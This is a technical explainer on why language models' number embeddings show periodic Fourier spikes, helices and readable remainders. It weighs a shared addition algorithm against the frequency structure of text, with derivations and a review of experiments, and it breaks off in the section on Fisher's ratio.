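# How far the structure of text explains periodic and helical number representations in language models

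## What has been found about numbers inside language models, and the two explanations

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues. It represents everything it processes as vectors, which are lists of up to several thousand numbers, so the numeral 47 has a vector just as the word "river" does. Researchers have found regular patterns in the vectors for consecutive integers. Some components repeat every 2, 5 or 10 integers. The vectors lie close to a curve that resembles a helix, and along certain directions they fall in numerical order. Models from different companies show much the same patterns, and there are two explanations for this. The models may all have learned the same way of adding, or they may all have learned from text in which people write and use numbers in the same way.

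### Tokens, embeddings and hidden states

Before a model receives any text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks, numbers or pieces of numbers. The model receives only each token's index in a fixed vocabulary. Tokenizers differ in how they cut numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 models, in which every integer from 0 to 999 is one token. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studies Google's Gemma 4, which receives 52 as two tokens, a 5 and a 2. When 47 is a single token, its index does not show that the number consists of the digits 4 and 7 or that it comes after 46, so any relation between the vectors for 46 and 47 must come from training.

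The embedding of a token is the learned vector that stands for it before the model has processed any context. The embedding of 47 is therefore the same in "47 + 5" and in "Route 47". The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and the vector that it holds at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. In the notation of Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

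$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l .$$

Here $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and $m$ comes from a small feed-forward network (an MLP) that works on each position separately. Each layer adds to what was already there, so a pattern in the embeddings can persist through many layers. After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state with one output vector per token to get the probability of each possible next token.

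### What a linear probe can and cannot show

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to a model's vectors, to test what someone could read from them. To test for remainders, Fu and colleagues' probe takes the embedding $e(n)$ and predicts $n \bmod T$, which is what is left when $n$ is divided by $T$. For $T = 10$ that is the last digit. Fu and colleagues score the probe on integers outside its training set with Cohen's kappa,

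$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T},$$

which is 0 at chance and 100% for a perfect probe. The correction matters. An accuracy of 55% gives a kappa of 50% on last digits and only 10% on odd versus even. Other probes go for the size of the number: *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) fits a predictor of $\log_2 x$ to the hidden states of a text that contains $x$.

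A successful probe shows little more than that the information is present in an accessible form. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, separate four claims that are easily confused when a probe scores well: that a concept is decodable, that the vectors form a particular shape, that the shape belongs to this concept rather than to a related one, and that the model's output depends on it. In their example, 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit of the answer may succeed by detecting the partial product. In three models doing two-digit addition and multiplication, 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept were decodable before any preprocessing. Of the 1,330 cases where the test of the third claim gave a result, 46 passed all four tests. Kumar and colleagues regard that count as conservative,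 since a case has to meet every threshold, but the gap between decodability and passing all four tests is too large for the thresholds alone to explain.

### The Fourier transform along the integers

To find components that repeat, researchers put the embeddings in the order 0, 1, 2 and so on and treat each coordinate as a signal, much as an engineer treats a sound recording, with $n$ in the place of time. The discrete Fourier transform of $N$ embeddings is

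$$F_{k/N} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} e(n)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\pi i k n}{N}\right), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, N-1 .$$

$F_{k/N}$ is a vector with one complex entry for each coordinate of the embedding. Its squared length is the power at frequency $k/N$, which corresponds to period $T = N/k$. A periodic spike at period $T$ is a peak in the power at frequency $1/T$ relative to nearby frequencies.

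A simple example has ten integers and a single coordinate that is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. At $k = 5$ the exponential factor equals the coordinate for every $n$, so each product is 1, the sum is 10, and the power is $(10/\sqrt{10})^2 = 10$. At every other $k$ the ten terms are spread evenly around a circle in the complex plane and cancel to zero, so the spectrum has one peak, at period 10/5 = 2.

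If the coordinate depends only on the last digit, in any way, it repeats every ten integers. When $N$ is a multiple of 10, all its power is then at frequencies that are multiples of 1/10, which correspond to periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, plus a constant term at frequency zero. Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 may therefore have a single source, which makes them weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

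### Spikes, helices and number lines

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model, and similar patterns in other pretrained models. Fu and colleagues have since found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined, including DeepSeek-V3 and several models of quite different design.

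The generalized helix is a claim about the shape of the whole set of vectors. Kantamneni and Tegmark model the hidden state for the number $n$ as $h_n = C\,B(n)^{\top}$, with

$$B(n) = \left[\, n,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{100} \,\right].$$

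One coordinate grows with $n$, and each cosine and sine pair goes around a circle once every $T$ integers. The matrix $C$, fitted by linear regression, places these nine functions in the model's larger space. A curve with one period would be an ordinary helix, like the thread of a screw, but this one has four periods, whose circles all share one axis. (For $T = 2$ the sine is zero at every integer, so the "circle" is two points.) They chose the periods 2, 5 and 10 from the spectrum. They chose 100 partly for its size in the spectrum and partly because they assumed a base-10 system should have that period, so its place in the formula is not an independent discovery. They fitted the curve in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and supported it with causal interventions. In the same three models, Kumar and colleagues find that the best-supported shapes at the token before the answer are a helix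 whose radius changes with the value and a torus. They take this as a refinement of the helix.

An ordered number line is a one-dimensional projection of the vectors that keeps the integers in order. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) reports such lines, with larger numbers packed more tightly. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) finds distances that follow the logarithm of the number.

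These reports are mostly compatible because they describe overlapping parts of one structure. The first entry of $B(n)$ is an evenly spaced number line, and the cosines and sines appear as spikes in a Fourier transform. The reports differ mainly on details such as the spacing, and on what the structure is for.

### A shared way of adding

The case for the first explanation starts from the fact that circles are useful for addition. If $a$ is at the angle $2\pi a/T$ on a circle, rotating it by $2\pi b/T$ gives the point for $(a+b) \bmod T$. In coordinates, this rotation uses the identity $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$ and the corresponding identity for sine. A few remainders and the sum's approximate size are enough to determine it. Zhou and colleagues use the example of 15 + 93. The circle of period 10 gives a last digit of 8, and if the slower components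 put the answer between 104 and 112, it must be 108.

Researchers found that small networks trained only on modular addition work in roughly this way, using a procedure now known as the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J does the same with helices. In their account, attention moves the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token, the feed-forward layers combine them into a helix for $a+b$, and later layers turn that into an answer. Because all three of their models hold a helix for $a+b$ at the last token, they see "compelling evidence" that all three use the Clock. The wider idea behind this is the universality hypothesis, which McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* as the view that networks with related tasks converge on similar internal solutions. If it holds, the number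 embeddings of different model families should closely resemble each other, as Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*.

This argument has a gap even for networks that only add, because the circle does not identify the circuit. The Clock and a rival circuit, the Pizza, start from the same circles. The Clock computes the point at the sum of the two angles, while the Pizza averages the two points and works from that average. McCracken and colleagues reply that both are versions of one abstract algorithm. They may well be right, but then whether two models "share an algorithm" depends on how finely one describes what they do.

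### The same text in the same notation

The second explanation is that the geometry reflects the structure of the input, meaning everything about numbers that is fixed before training begins: how often they occur, what they occur with, how people write them and how the tokenizer splits them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) make the strongest version of this argument in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They start from word-embedding models, which learn only from how often words appear near each other. Suppose that how often any two months appear near each other, corrected for how common each month is, depends only on the interval between them. They prove, without reference to any task, that the embeddings then vary as sines and cosines, which puts the months on a circle, and that the same condition on a sequence with two ends, such as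 historical years or a number line, gives a rippled curve.

Fu and colleagues borrow the term convergent evolution from biology, where unrelated animals under similar pressures evolve similar eyes. For language models, the pressures are the training data and the tokenizer. Their most telling example is GloVe, a method for making word embeddings. GloVe does not add numbers, but its number embeddings still have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, so a spike alone is not evidence that a model adds in a particular way.

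### Why both can be partly true

The second explanation is about where the geometry comes from. The first is partly about that and partly about what the geometry does, so some of each can hold. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how. GPT-2-small, trained from scratch on addition, reached 53.95% accuracy on new sums. When they gave it number embeddings from a pretrained model, froze them, and trained everything else from random values, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds. The embeddings owed nothing to that addition training, and the new layers learned to add with them. (General text contains some sums, of course, so the experiment does not prove that arithmetic played no part in forming the embeddings.)

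Training on addition alone can also produce the geometry. Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on sums of up to nine digits, with numbers split into several tokens, and probes could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When the sums were small enough for every number to be a single token, the probes' accuracy stayed near chance. This fits the earlier result, since Zhou and colleagues also used single-token numbers. Readable remainders can therefore arise in at least two ways, and it is not possible to tell from the finished embeddings which one produced them in a given model.

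A model can also use some of its circles for addition and not others. Llama 3.1 8B places the months on a circle of twelve, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) find in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it answers "what month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 with components of period 2, 5 and 10, then converting 14 into February. Models may differ in how much they rely on these components. In a comparison by Juan and colleagues, the directions closest to Fourier components recovered 84% of a causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B and 23% in Gemma 4.

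### Permits, favours, forces

"The text explains the geometry" can mean three things of very different strength. The structure of the text permits a geometry if at least one model that fits the text has it. It favours the geometry if ordinary training produces it more often, or more clearly, than it would without that structure. It forces the geometry if every model that fits the text must have it.

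The choice between them decides how much a resemblance between models is worth as evidence for a shared algorithm. That worth depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{same geometry} \mid \text{shared algorithm})}{P(\text{same geometry} \mid \text{no shared algorithm})} .$$

If the text forces the geometry, both probabilities are 1 for models that fit the text, and the resemblance is no evidence. If the text merely permits the geometry, the lower probability may be tiny, and a resemblance across dozens of models needs a further cause. A common way of adding is an obvious candidate. If the text favours the geometry, the strength of the evidence lies between these two cases and depends on how strongly the text favours it.

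The three claims also need different evidence. One trained model is enough to show "permits", but showing "favours" requires changing the text and training again. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each passage with those from another, kappa for the last digit fell from 85.4% to 28.8%, so the link between numbers and the words around them favours readable remainders. A single counterexample refutes "forces", but it must be a model that fits the text. An LSTM, an older kind of network, trained on the same 10 billion tokens as a Transformer (the design behind most current language models), had the spikes but no readable remainders. A defender of "forces" could answer that an LSTM predicts text less well and so falls outside the claim. That defence is harder to make for the Transformer itself. Changing its optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights during training, moved kappa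 from 85.4% to 72.1%, so the text alone does not determine how readable the remainders are.

One theorem seems to show that a model's next-token probabilities force the form of its representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models that give the next token $y$ after the text $x$ a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)^{\top} g(y))$, where $f(x)$ is the final hidden state and $g(y)$ the output vector. If two such models agree exactly on every probability, and the vectors of one of them span its whole space, then $f(x) = A f'(x)$ for some invertible matrix $A$. This map can turn a circle into an ellipse, but anything a linear probe can read from one model's final hidden states can also be read linearly from the other's. The map also turns one generalized helix into another, because $A\,C\,B(n)^{\top}$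 is again a matrix times $B(n)^{\top}$.

Two separately trained models never agree exactly, however, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that near agreement in their predictions does not guarantee a linear relation between their hidden states. They take two models whose final hidden states have no linear relation and lengthen the output vectors. Both models become almost certain of the same answers, so the difference between their predictions shrinks towards zero, while the hidden states stay as unlike as before. This does not show that language models differ in this way in practice, because the construction relies on near certainty, which ordinary text seldom allows, since it has many possible continuations. Even for exact agreement, the theorem establishes only that two models match each other, not what shape they share. It covers final hidden states and output vectors, and applies to the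 input embeddings, where the spikes were first found, only in models that use one table of vectors for both input and output.

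## Periodic spikes that come from how often each number is written

The simplest statistic about a number in a text is how often it occurs. If each number's embedding encoded only this frequency, the embeddings could still have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, because people favour round numbers, which come at regular intervals. For example, 370 is more common than 369 and 371.

### Small numbers and round numbers

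Dehaene and Mehler (1992), in *Cross-Linguistic Regularities in the Frequency of Number Words*, compared seven languages and found that frequency falls as numbers get larger, with local rises at 10, 12, 15, 20, 50 and 100. Jansen and Pollmann (2001), in *On Round Numbers*, found that size and roundness also influence frequency in Dutch, English, German and French texts. They treat roundness as a matter of degree, based on four properties. A number has "10-ness" if it is a power of ten multiplied by a whole number from one to nine, as 40 and 300 are. "2-ness", "5-ness" and "2½-ness" are defined the same way, except that the power of ten is first multiplied by 2, 5 or 2½. For example, 750 has 2½-ness because it is three times 250. Numbers with more of these properties are more common.

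*Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed counts for English, based on more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus. The number 100 occurs 14,819 times, compared with 881 times for 99 and 429 times for 101. Part of the reason is that speakers use round numbers loosely, so "100 people" can describe a crowd of 103, but not the reverse. Woodin and colleagues also fitted a regression to every integer from 1 to 1 million to estimate how much each kind of roundness adds to the natural logarithm of a number's frequency, controlling for its size. Being a multiple of 10 adds 2.45, which makes a number about 11.6 times as frequent, and 10-ness adds a further 4.46. Being a multiple of 5 adds only 0.06, with a 95% interval that just includes zero, so English writers show little preference for fives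 beyond a few favourites such as 25 and 75.

The web shows similar peaks at numbers ending in 0. In December 2004, Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira used a search engine to count the pages containing each integer from 1 to 100,000, as described in *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*. The page counts fell roughly as $n^{-1.3}$ for non-round numbers but only as $n^{-0.5}$ for powers of ten, so larger powers of ten are more common relative to their neighbours. *Rounding and magnitude*, an analysis of the British corpus and a large American one, reports the same trend for round numbers in general.

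*Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) examined the 22.4-terabyte text collection used to train the OLMo 2 models. Its leading digits closely follow Benford's law, by which a number begins with the digit $d$ with probability $\log_{10}(1 + 1/d)$, about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. This confirms the preference for small numbers but does not explain the spikes. The leading digit of a three-digit number stays the same for a hundred consecutive integers, whereas the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 depend on the last digit. A smooth decline in how often numbers appear produces a smooth spectrum, highest at the lowest frequencies, so the spikes must come from rounding.

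Token counts differ somewhat from linguists' counts. Counts of digit tokens exclude spelled-out numbers, which make up two thirds of the numbers from 1 to 9 in the British corpus, though writers there use numerals 93% of the time from 10 to 999,999. Token counts also include pieces of longer numbers, such as the 500 in 12,500. Neither difference removes the preference for tens.

### One habit of rounding gives five periods

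Take the integers from 0 to 999 and a single coordinate that equals $b$ at every multiple of 10 and 0 everywhere else. Only the hundred terms with $n = 10m$ contribute to the Fourier transform:

$$F_{k/1000} = \frac{b}{\sqrt{1000}} \sum_{m=0}^{99} \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\pi i k m}{100}\right).$$

If $k$ is a multiple of 100, every exponent is a whole number of turns, so every term is 1 and the sum is 100. For any other $k$ the terms are spread evenly around the circle and cancel. The transform is therefore $100b/\sqrt{1000}$ at the frequencies 1/10, 2/10, 3/10, 4/10 and 5/10, and zero between them. The power at each of the five is $10{,}000\,b^2/1000 = 10b^2$. (Frequencies above 1/2 mirror those below it, and frequency zero reflects only the average.)

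These frequencies correspond to periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. Period 2 appears although nobody in the example prefers even numbers as such.

Now add a second bonus $c$ to every multiple of 5, so that the tens have $b + c$ and the numbers 5, 15, 25 and so on have $c$. There are 200 multiples of 5, and their terms line up only when $k$ is a multiple of 200. They contribute $200c/\sqrt{1000}$ at frequencies 1/5 and 2/5 and nothing elsewhere. The two contributions add before squaring:

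| Frequency | Period | Power, bonus on tens | Power, bonus on tens and fives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 | $10b^2$ | $10b^2$ |
| 2/10 | 5 | $10b^2$ | $10(b+2c)^2$ |
| 3/10 | 10/3 | $10b^2$ | $10b^2$ |
| 4/10 | 5/2 | $10b^2$ | $10(b+2c)^2$ |
| 5/10 | 2 | $10b^2$ | $10b^2$ |

If $c$ is half of $b$, the peaks at periods 5 and 5/2 are four times as high as the others. The estimates for English on the logarithmic scale are $b = 2.45$ and $c = 0.06$, which make these peaks only slightly higher than the others, at 66 against 60.

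In raw counts from real text, the bonus shrinks as numbers grow. The gap in occurrences between 900 and 901, for example, is much smaller than the gap between 10 and 11. The hundred bonuses still add in phase at the five frequencies, so the peaks stay equally high, but they no longer cancel exactly between those frequencies, so each peak widens at its base. Some numbers are also common for other reasons. Dorogovtsev and colleagues found 777 on 1.65 times as many pages as its non-round neighbours. One such number with an excess of $h$ adds $h^2/1000$ at every frequency, which raises the background without making a peak.

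Page counts also scatter by about 10% among non-round numbers of similar size. If these deviations have standard deviation $s$ and are unrelated from one number to the next, they add an average power of $s^2$ at every frequency. A rounding bonus equal to the scatter, $b = s$, would still give peaks ten times as high as that background. So a 10% preference for tens would be easy to see in the spectrum, and the actual preference is far larger.

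Fu and colleagues checked this on 10 billion tokens of training text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They replaced each integer's embedding with its share of the number tokens. The spectrum of these shares, computed without any model, has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

### How frequency gets into an embedding

Suppose the context makes clear that a number comes next but gives no hint which one. The best prediction is then each number's overall share $p_n$, and the scores that the model computes from its final hidden state $f(x)$ and output vectors $g(n)$ have to satisfy

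$$f(x)^{\top} g(n) = \log p_n + C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ is the same for every $n$. Taking the Fourier transform of both sides along the integers removes $C(x)$ at every frequency except zero. If $G_\nu$ is the transform of the output vectors and $L_\nu$ that of $\log p_n$, then $f(x)^{\top} G_\nu = L_\nu$, and so

$$\|G_\nu\|^2 \ \ge\ \frac{|L_\nu|^2}{\|f(x)\|^2}.$$

A peak in the logarithms of the counts therefore forces the output vectors to have some minimum power at the same frequency, at least in a model that fits such text and has no separate bias for each token. It does not strictly force a peak there, since neighbouring frequencies might be just as strong for other reasons. A constant bonus for multiples of ten is a reasonable model because, if they are a fixed number of times as common as their neighbours, taking logarithms turns that factor into a fixed addition.

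In ordinary text the context usually gives some hint, and the base rates matter most where the hint is weak. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that, as expected, two early models, BERT and GPT-2, encode word frequency along a particular direction in the space of output vectors, and that a bias in the last block raises the probabilities of common words. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) adds that keeping frequent tokens among the top candidates is partly a strategy models learn in training, and that the tokens they rank highly are those frequent in the kind of text at hand.

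The same effect occurs with numbers. Shao and colleagues built arithmetic problems whose correct answers use all ten digits equally often. Mistral-7B still often wrote the digit 1 more than 12% of the time, and in wrong answers, the first incorrect digit was skewed even more towards small values. They traced most of this bias to a small group of neurons in the late feed-forward layers. Base rates can therefore also be stored outside the token vectors, which weakens but does not eliminate the link between frequency and embeddings in a large model.

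The explanation so far covers output vectors, but the spikes to be explained are in the input embeddings. Some models use one table for both, which is called weight tying, so in those models the explanation applies directly to the input embeddings. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each role shapes the shared table. In the first 1,000 training steps of a tied OLMo model with 1 billion parameters, about 70% of the training signal came from the output side. After the vector spaces were aligned, the vectors of a fully trained tied model had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the output table of a comparable untied model and 0.53 with its input table. These results come from single training runs, but comparisons in other model families gave similar results.

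A 2024 result on GPT-2, which is a tied model, fits this account well. Zhou and colleagues clustered its number embeddings and found that the clusters followed size and whether a number is a multiple of 10. These two properties govern how often people write a number, but they are also useful for arithmetic, so we cannot tell from the clusters alone whether frequency or arithmetic explains them.

Many large models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, have untied embeddings, and their input embeddings have spikes too. Frequency can affect these input embeddings, but less directly. Training adjusts a token's input vector only when the token occurs, so a common number gets more updates than a rare one. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that rarer words end up closer to their random starting vectors, and that only the 100 most common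 words lose all trace of those vectors. If round numbers move further from their starting vectors in a shared direction, the distance moved is a signal that repeats every ten integers.

There is less evidence for this second route. Lopardo and colleagues compared the lengths of the vectors with token frequency after 20 billion tokens of training. In tied tables and untied output tables, length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in their sample and then declined. The untied input vectors had barely moved and were all of similar length. The pattern may appear in them later, since models train on far more text than that, or other properties of numbers may shape an untied input table first. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) shows that when a model starts from small random weights, its input embeddings first reflect which outputs go with each token, and only later how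 the token combines with its context. For a number, those outputs include the words that tend to follow it, so even the early embeddings reflect more than its frequency.

### The same spikes in very different systems

If frequency is enough, the spikes should appear in almost anything that learns from text, whatever its design. Fu and colleagues found them in Transformers from GPT-2 to Llama 4, in the recurrent model xLSTM, and in Kimi-Linear. They also found them in Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, which are state-space models and process text by updating a running state instead of using attention. Word embeddings made with FastText have the spikes too, as do those made with GloVe.

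The word embeddings are the most striking cases, but they are not the clearest evidence that the spikes come from frequency. GloVe fits a separate bias for each word, which can capture much of the word's frequency outside its vector. FastText builds a word's vector partly from strings of characters inside the word, so the vector can encode a number's last digits through spelling. For example, 370 and 470 can share a component for "70".

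Fu and colleagues also trained several models on the same 10 billion tokens, which allows a more controlled comparison. A Transformer and two recurrent models, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, had nearly identical spectra with either of two optimizers. An LSTM had even higher peaks, and its spectrum closely resembled that of the raw token counts. Fu and colleagues infer that the LSTM's number embeddings contain little information beyond how often each number appears.

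Spikes would almost certainly have the same geometry even without a shared algorithm, so the resemblance is almost no evidence for one.

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found waves in the number embeddings of a range of open models, but OLMo 2 32B departed from this pattern. Shao and colleagues found the usual skew towards small digits in that model's training text, so unusual number statistics are not an obvious explanation. The spikes may still be present without clean waves, but this exception is a reason to say "every system examined" rather than "every system".

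### Redrawing every number at random

The most direct test is Fu and colleagues' Unigram Replace experiment. They replaced each number token in the training text with an independent random draw from the overall distribution of number tokens, so a recipe that called for an oven at 350 degrees might now call for 12. The number 350 stays as common as before, but it is no longer more likely to appear near "degrees", or near 375, than any other number of the same frequency. They then trained a 300-million-parameter Transformer on the altered text. Its spectrum was nearly the same as that of the model trained on the original text, with peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, although a linear probe could no longer read remainders from the embeddings.

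This matches the prediction from the argument about output scores. In the altered text, the context gives no hint about which number comes next, so the equation for the scores applies exactly to the best possible model.

Redrawing the numbers also makes them interchangeable as inputs, because what follows a number no longer depends on which number it is. Almost all the pressure to give 350 and 351 different vectors therefore comes from predicting them as outputs. Every model in these experiments uses tied embeddings, so learning to predict numbers changes the input embeddings directly. The result is strong evidence that frequency can produce the spikes through tied embeddings. It doesn't show whether frequency alone would produce the same spikes in the input embeddings of an untied model such as DeepSeek-V3. Running Unigram Replace with separate input and output embeddings would settle that.

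### Enough, but perhaps not the only source

Fu and colleagues say that the spikes require only token frequencies. Their experiment supports the claim that frequencies are enough to produce spikes, but it doesn't show that frequencies alone cause them in a normally trained model. They limited how many numbers could interact, shortened the context, or exchanged numbers between passages. Round numbers remained more common after each of these changes, so none of them tested whether the spikes would persist without uneven frequencies. To test this, an experiment could select passages so that all thousand integers are equally common while each stays in its natural context. If the spikes survived, they would have a second source in the text.

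The spectra barely changed when the redrawing removed everything except how often each number is written, which is some evidence that whatever it removed contributed little. But the spectrum adds up power over all coordinates, and Fu and colleagues divide it by its median, so two sets of embeddings can have the same curve and quite different contents. A spike that comes from rounding needs only one direction, which separates multiples of ten from other numbers but barely distinguishes numbers ending in 3 from those ending in 7. An equally high spike could come from many directions that together separate all ten last digits.

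Some evidence suggests that the spikes also have other sources. Fu and colleagues made embeddings from a table of positive pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent. This divides out the frequency of each word, and the spikes are still clear. The correction is imperfect because estimates for rare words are noisier, so some effect of frequency may remain. The models trained only on long sums provide cleaner evidence. A program generated those sums without the human preference for round numbers, and the embeddings still had sharp peaks at the expected periods.

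Rounding alone does not quite explain the heights of the peaks. As the table shows, bonuses on tens and fives give the same power at period 10/3 as at period 10, whatever the values of $b$ and $c$. This holds even if the embedding depends on frequency in a complicated way, as long as it is the same for all the tens, for all the other fives and for all remaining numbers. The peaks that Zhou and colleagues list for GPT-2-XL include none at 10/3. A peak there could have fallen just below their threshold. Otherwise those embeddings must differ within the tens, the other fives or the remaining numbers.

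## Remainders that can be read from an embedding, and what training needs to produce them

A model has readable remainders for a divisor $T$ if a linear probe can predict $n \bmod T$ from the embedding of $n$. The probe has to succeed on integers outside its training set, because embeddings have so many coordinates that a linear probe can fit almost any labels on its training integers. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 4,096 coordinates for each of 1,000 integers. Fu and colleagues call the appearance of spikes spectral convergence and the appearance of readable remainders geometric convergence.

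An embedding can have clear peaks in its spectrum without having readable remainders. The coordinate from the rounding example, which equals $b$ at multiples of 10 and 0 elsewhere, has such peaks but takes only two values, so a probe for the last digit can give only two different answers. The best such probe answers 0 for multiples of 10 and one other digit for all the rest, which is right for 200 of the first 1,000 integers, a kappa of 11%. Two coordinates that place $n$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi n/10$ have a single spectral peak, at period 10, and a probe can read every last digit from them because a straight line can separate any one of the ten points from the other nine.

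### What the power at a period measures

Fu and colleagues prove an exact relation between the spectrum and the positions of the remainder classes. Take $N$ embeddings, with $N$ a multiple of $T$, and sort the integers into $T$ classes by remainder. Let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of the class with remainder $r$, and $\mu$ the average of all the embeddings. The variance between classes is

$$V_B = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{r=0}^{T-1} \|\mu_r - \mu\|^2 ,$$

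and the period-$T$ power is the total power at the multiples of $1/T$, leaving out frequency zero:

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} \|F_{\ell/T}\|^2 .$$

At frequency $\ell/T$, the factor $\exp(-2\pi i \ell n/T)$ in the Fourier transform has the same value for all integers with the same remainder. Replacing each embedding with the average of its class therefore leaves the sum unchanged, and since each class has $N/T$ members,

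$$F_{\ell/T} = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{T} \sum_{r=0}^{T-1} \mu_r \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\pi i \ell r}{T}\right).$$

The right-hand side is, up to a constant, the Fourier transform of the $T$ class averages. A Fourier transform preserves the sum of squared lengths, up to a constant that depends only on how one scales it, and this gives

$$V_B = \frac{\Phi_T}{N}.$$

The ten integers, with +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd numbers, give an easy check. The class averages are +1 and −1, so the variance between them is 1. The power at period 2 was 10, which is $N$ times that variance.

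The power at all the other nonzero frequencies, divided by $N$, is the variance within classes, which measures how far the embeddings in a class lie from their average. So the spectrum splits the variance of the embeddings into a part that distinguishes remainders and a part that does not. A linear probe's success also depends on whether the two parts lie in the same direction, which the spectrum does not show.

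### The same spectrum with and without readable remainders

To show that power at a period is not enough, Fu and colleagues construct an embedding with a single coordinate,

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T \rfloor ,$$

where $\lfloor n/T \rfloor$ is $n/T$ rounded down. With $T = 5$ and $N = 25$, this cuts the integers into five blocks, 0 to 4, 5 to 9 and so on. $A$ is the step between neighbours in a block and $B$ is the step from one block to the next.

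When $A = 1$, changing $B$ moves all five class averages by the same amount, so their differences from the overall average stay at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The variance between classes therefore stays at 2, and the period-5 power stays at 50.

If $B$ is 0.1, integers with the same remainder lie within 0.4 of each other, while a step from one remainder to the next is 1. The integers therefore form five separate clusters, one for each remainder, and a probe can correctly classify all 25 by remainder. If $B$ is greater than 4, each block starts beyond the end of the previous one. The integers then lie along the axis in their natural order, and their remainders run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1 and so on.

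A linear probe with five classes computes a score $w_c x + b_c$ for each class $c$ and picks the class with the highest score. Each score is a straight line in $x$, and two straight lines cross at most once, so the probe can cut the axis into at most five intervals, with one answer in each. The 25 integers form five runs of five, and a single answer is right once in each run. Each of the four cuts can add at most one correct answer, so the probe gets at most 5 + 4 = 9 of the 25 right, or 36%.

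A probe can reach this limit by answering 0 for every integer from 0 to 20, which is right five times, and then 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the last four. That gives a kappa of 20%, mostly from those last four integers. With more integers, the limit falls towards chance. For $T = 10$ and $N = 1000$, it is 10.9%, a kappa of 1%. Meanwhile, increasing $A$, and $B$ to match, can make the power arbitrarily high.

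At $B = 5$ the formula gives $e(n) = n$, so the construction includes an ordinary number line. The number line has power at period 5 because integers with remainder 4 are on average larger than integers with remainder 0. But it has no peak there, since its power declines smoothly from low frequencies to high ones. With $T = 10$ and many integers, once the blocks no longer overlap, the power at period 10 is at most about 1.2 times the power at neighbouring frequencies, which is hardly a spike. The theorem is about power, and the rounding coordinate is the better example of a tall peak with unreadable digits.

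The construction also requires the remainder and the block to share one axis. Suppose they are on separate axes instead, so that the embedding of $n$ is the pair $(n \bmod 5,\ 5\lfloor n/5 \rfloor)$. The remainder term has power only at multiples of 1/5, and the block term only at other frequencies, so the pair has the same power spectrum as the number line, apart from frequency zero. But a probe can read every remainder perfectly from the first coordinate. Two sets of embeddings with the same spectrum can therefore have kappas of 20% and 100%, and the higher score does not require a peak. In an informal summary, Fu and colleagues describe the two terms as lying on independent axes, which would make the construction fail, but their proof puts both on one axis.

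### How scatter within a class hides a remainder

Fisher's ratio is the standard measure of how well a direction separates classes. It is the variance between classes divided by the variance within them, after the embeddings are projected onto that direction. The number line has only one direction, and its ratio is 2/50, or 0.04. In the two-coordinate version, the first axis has a variance of 2 between classes and 0 within them, so its ratio is infinite.

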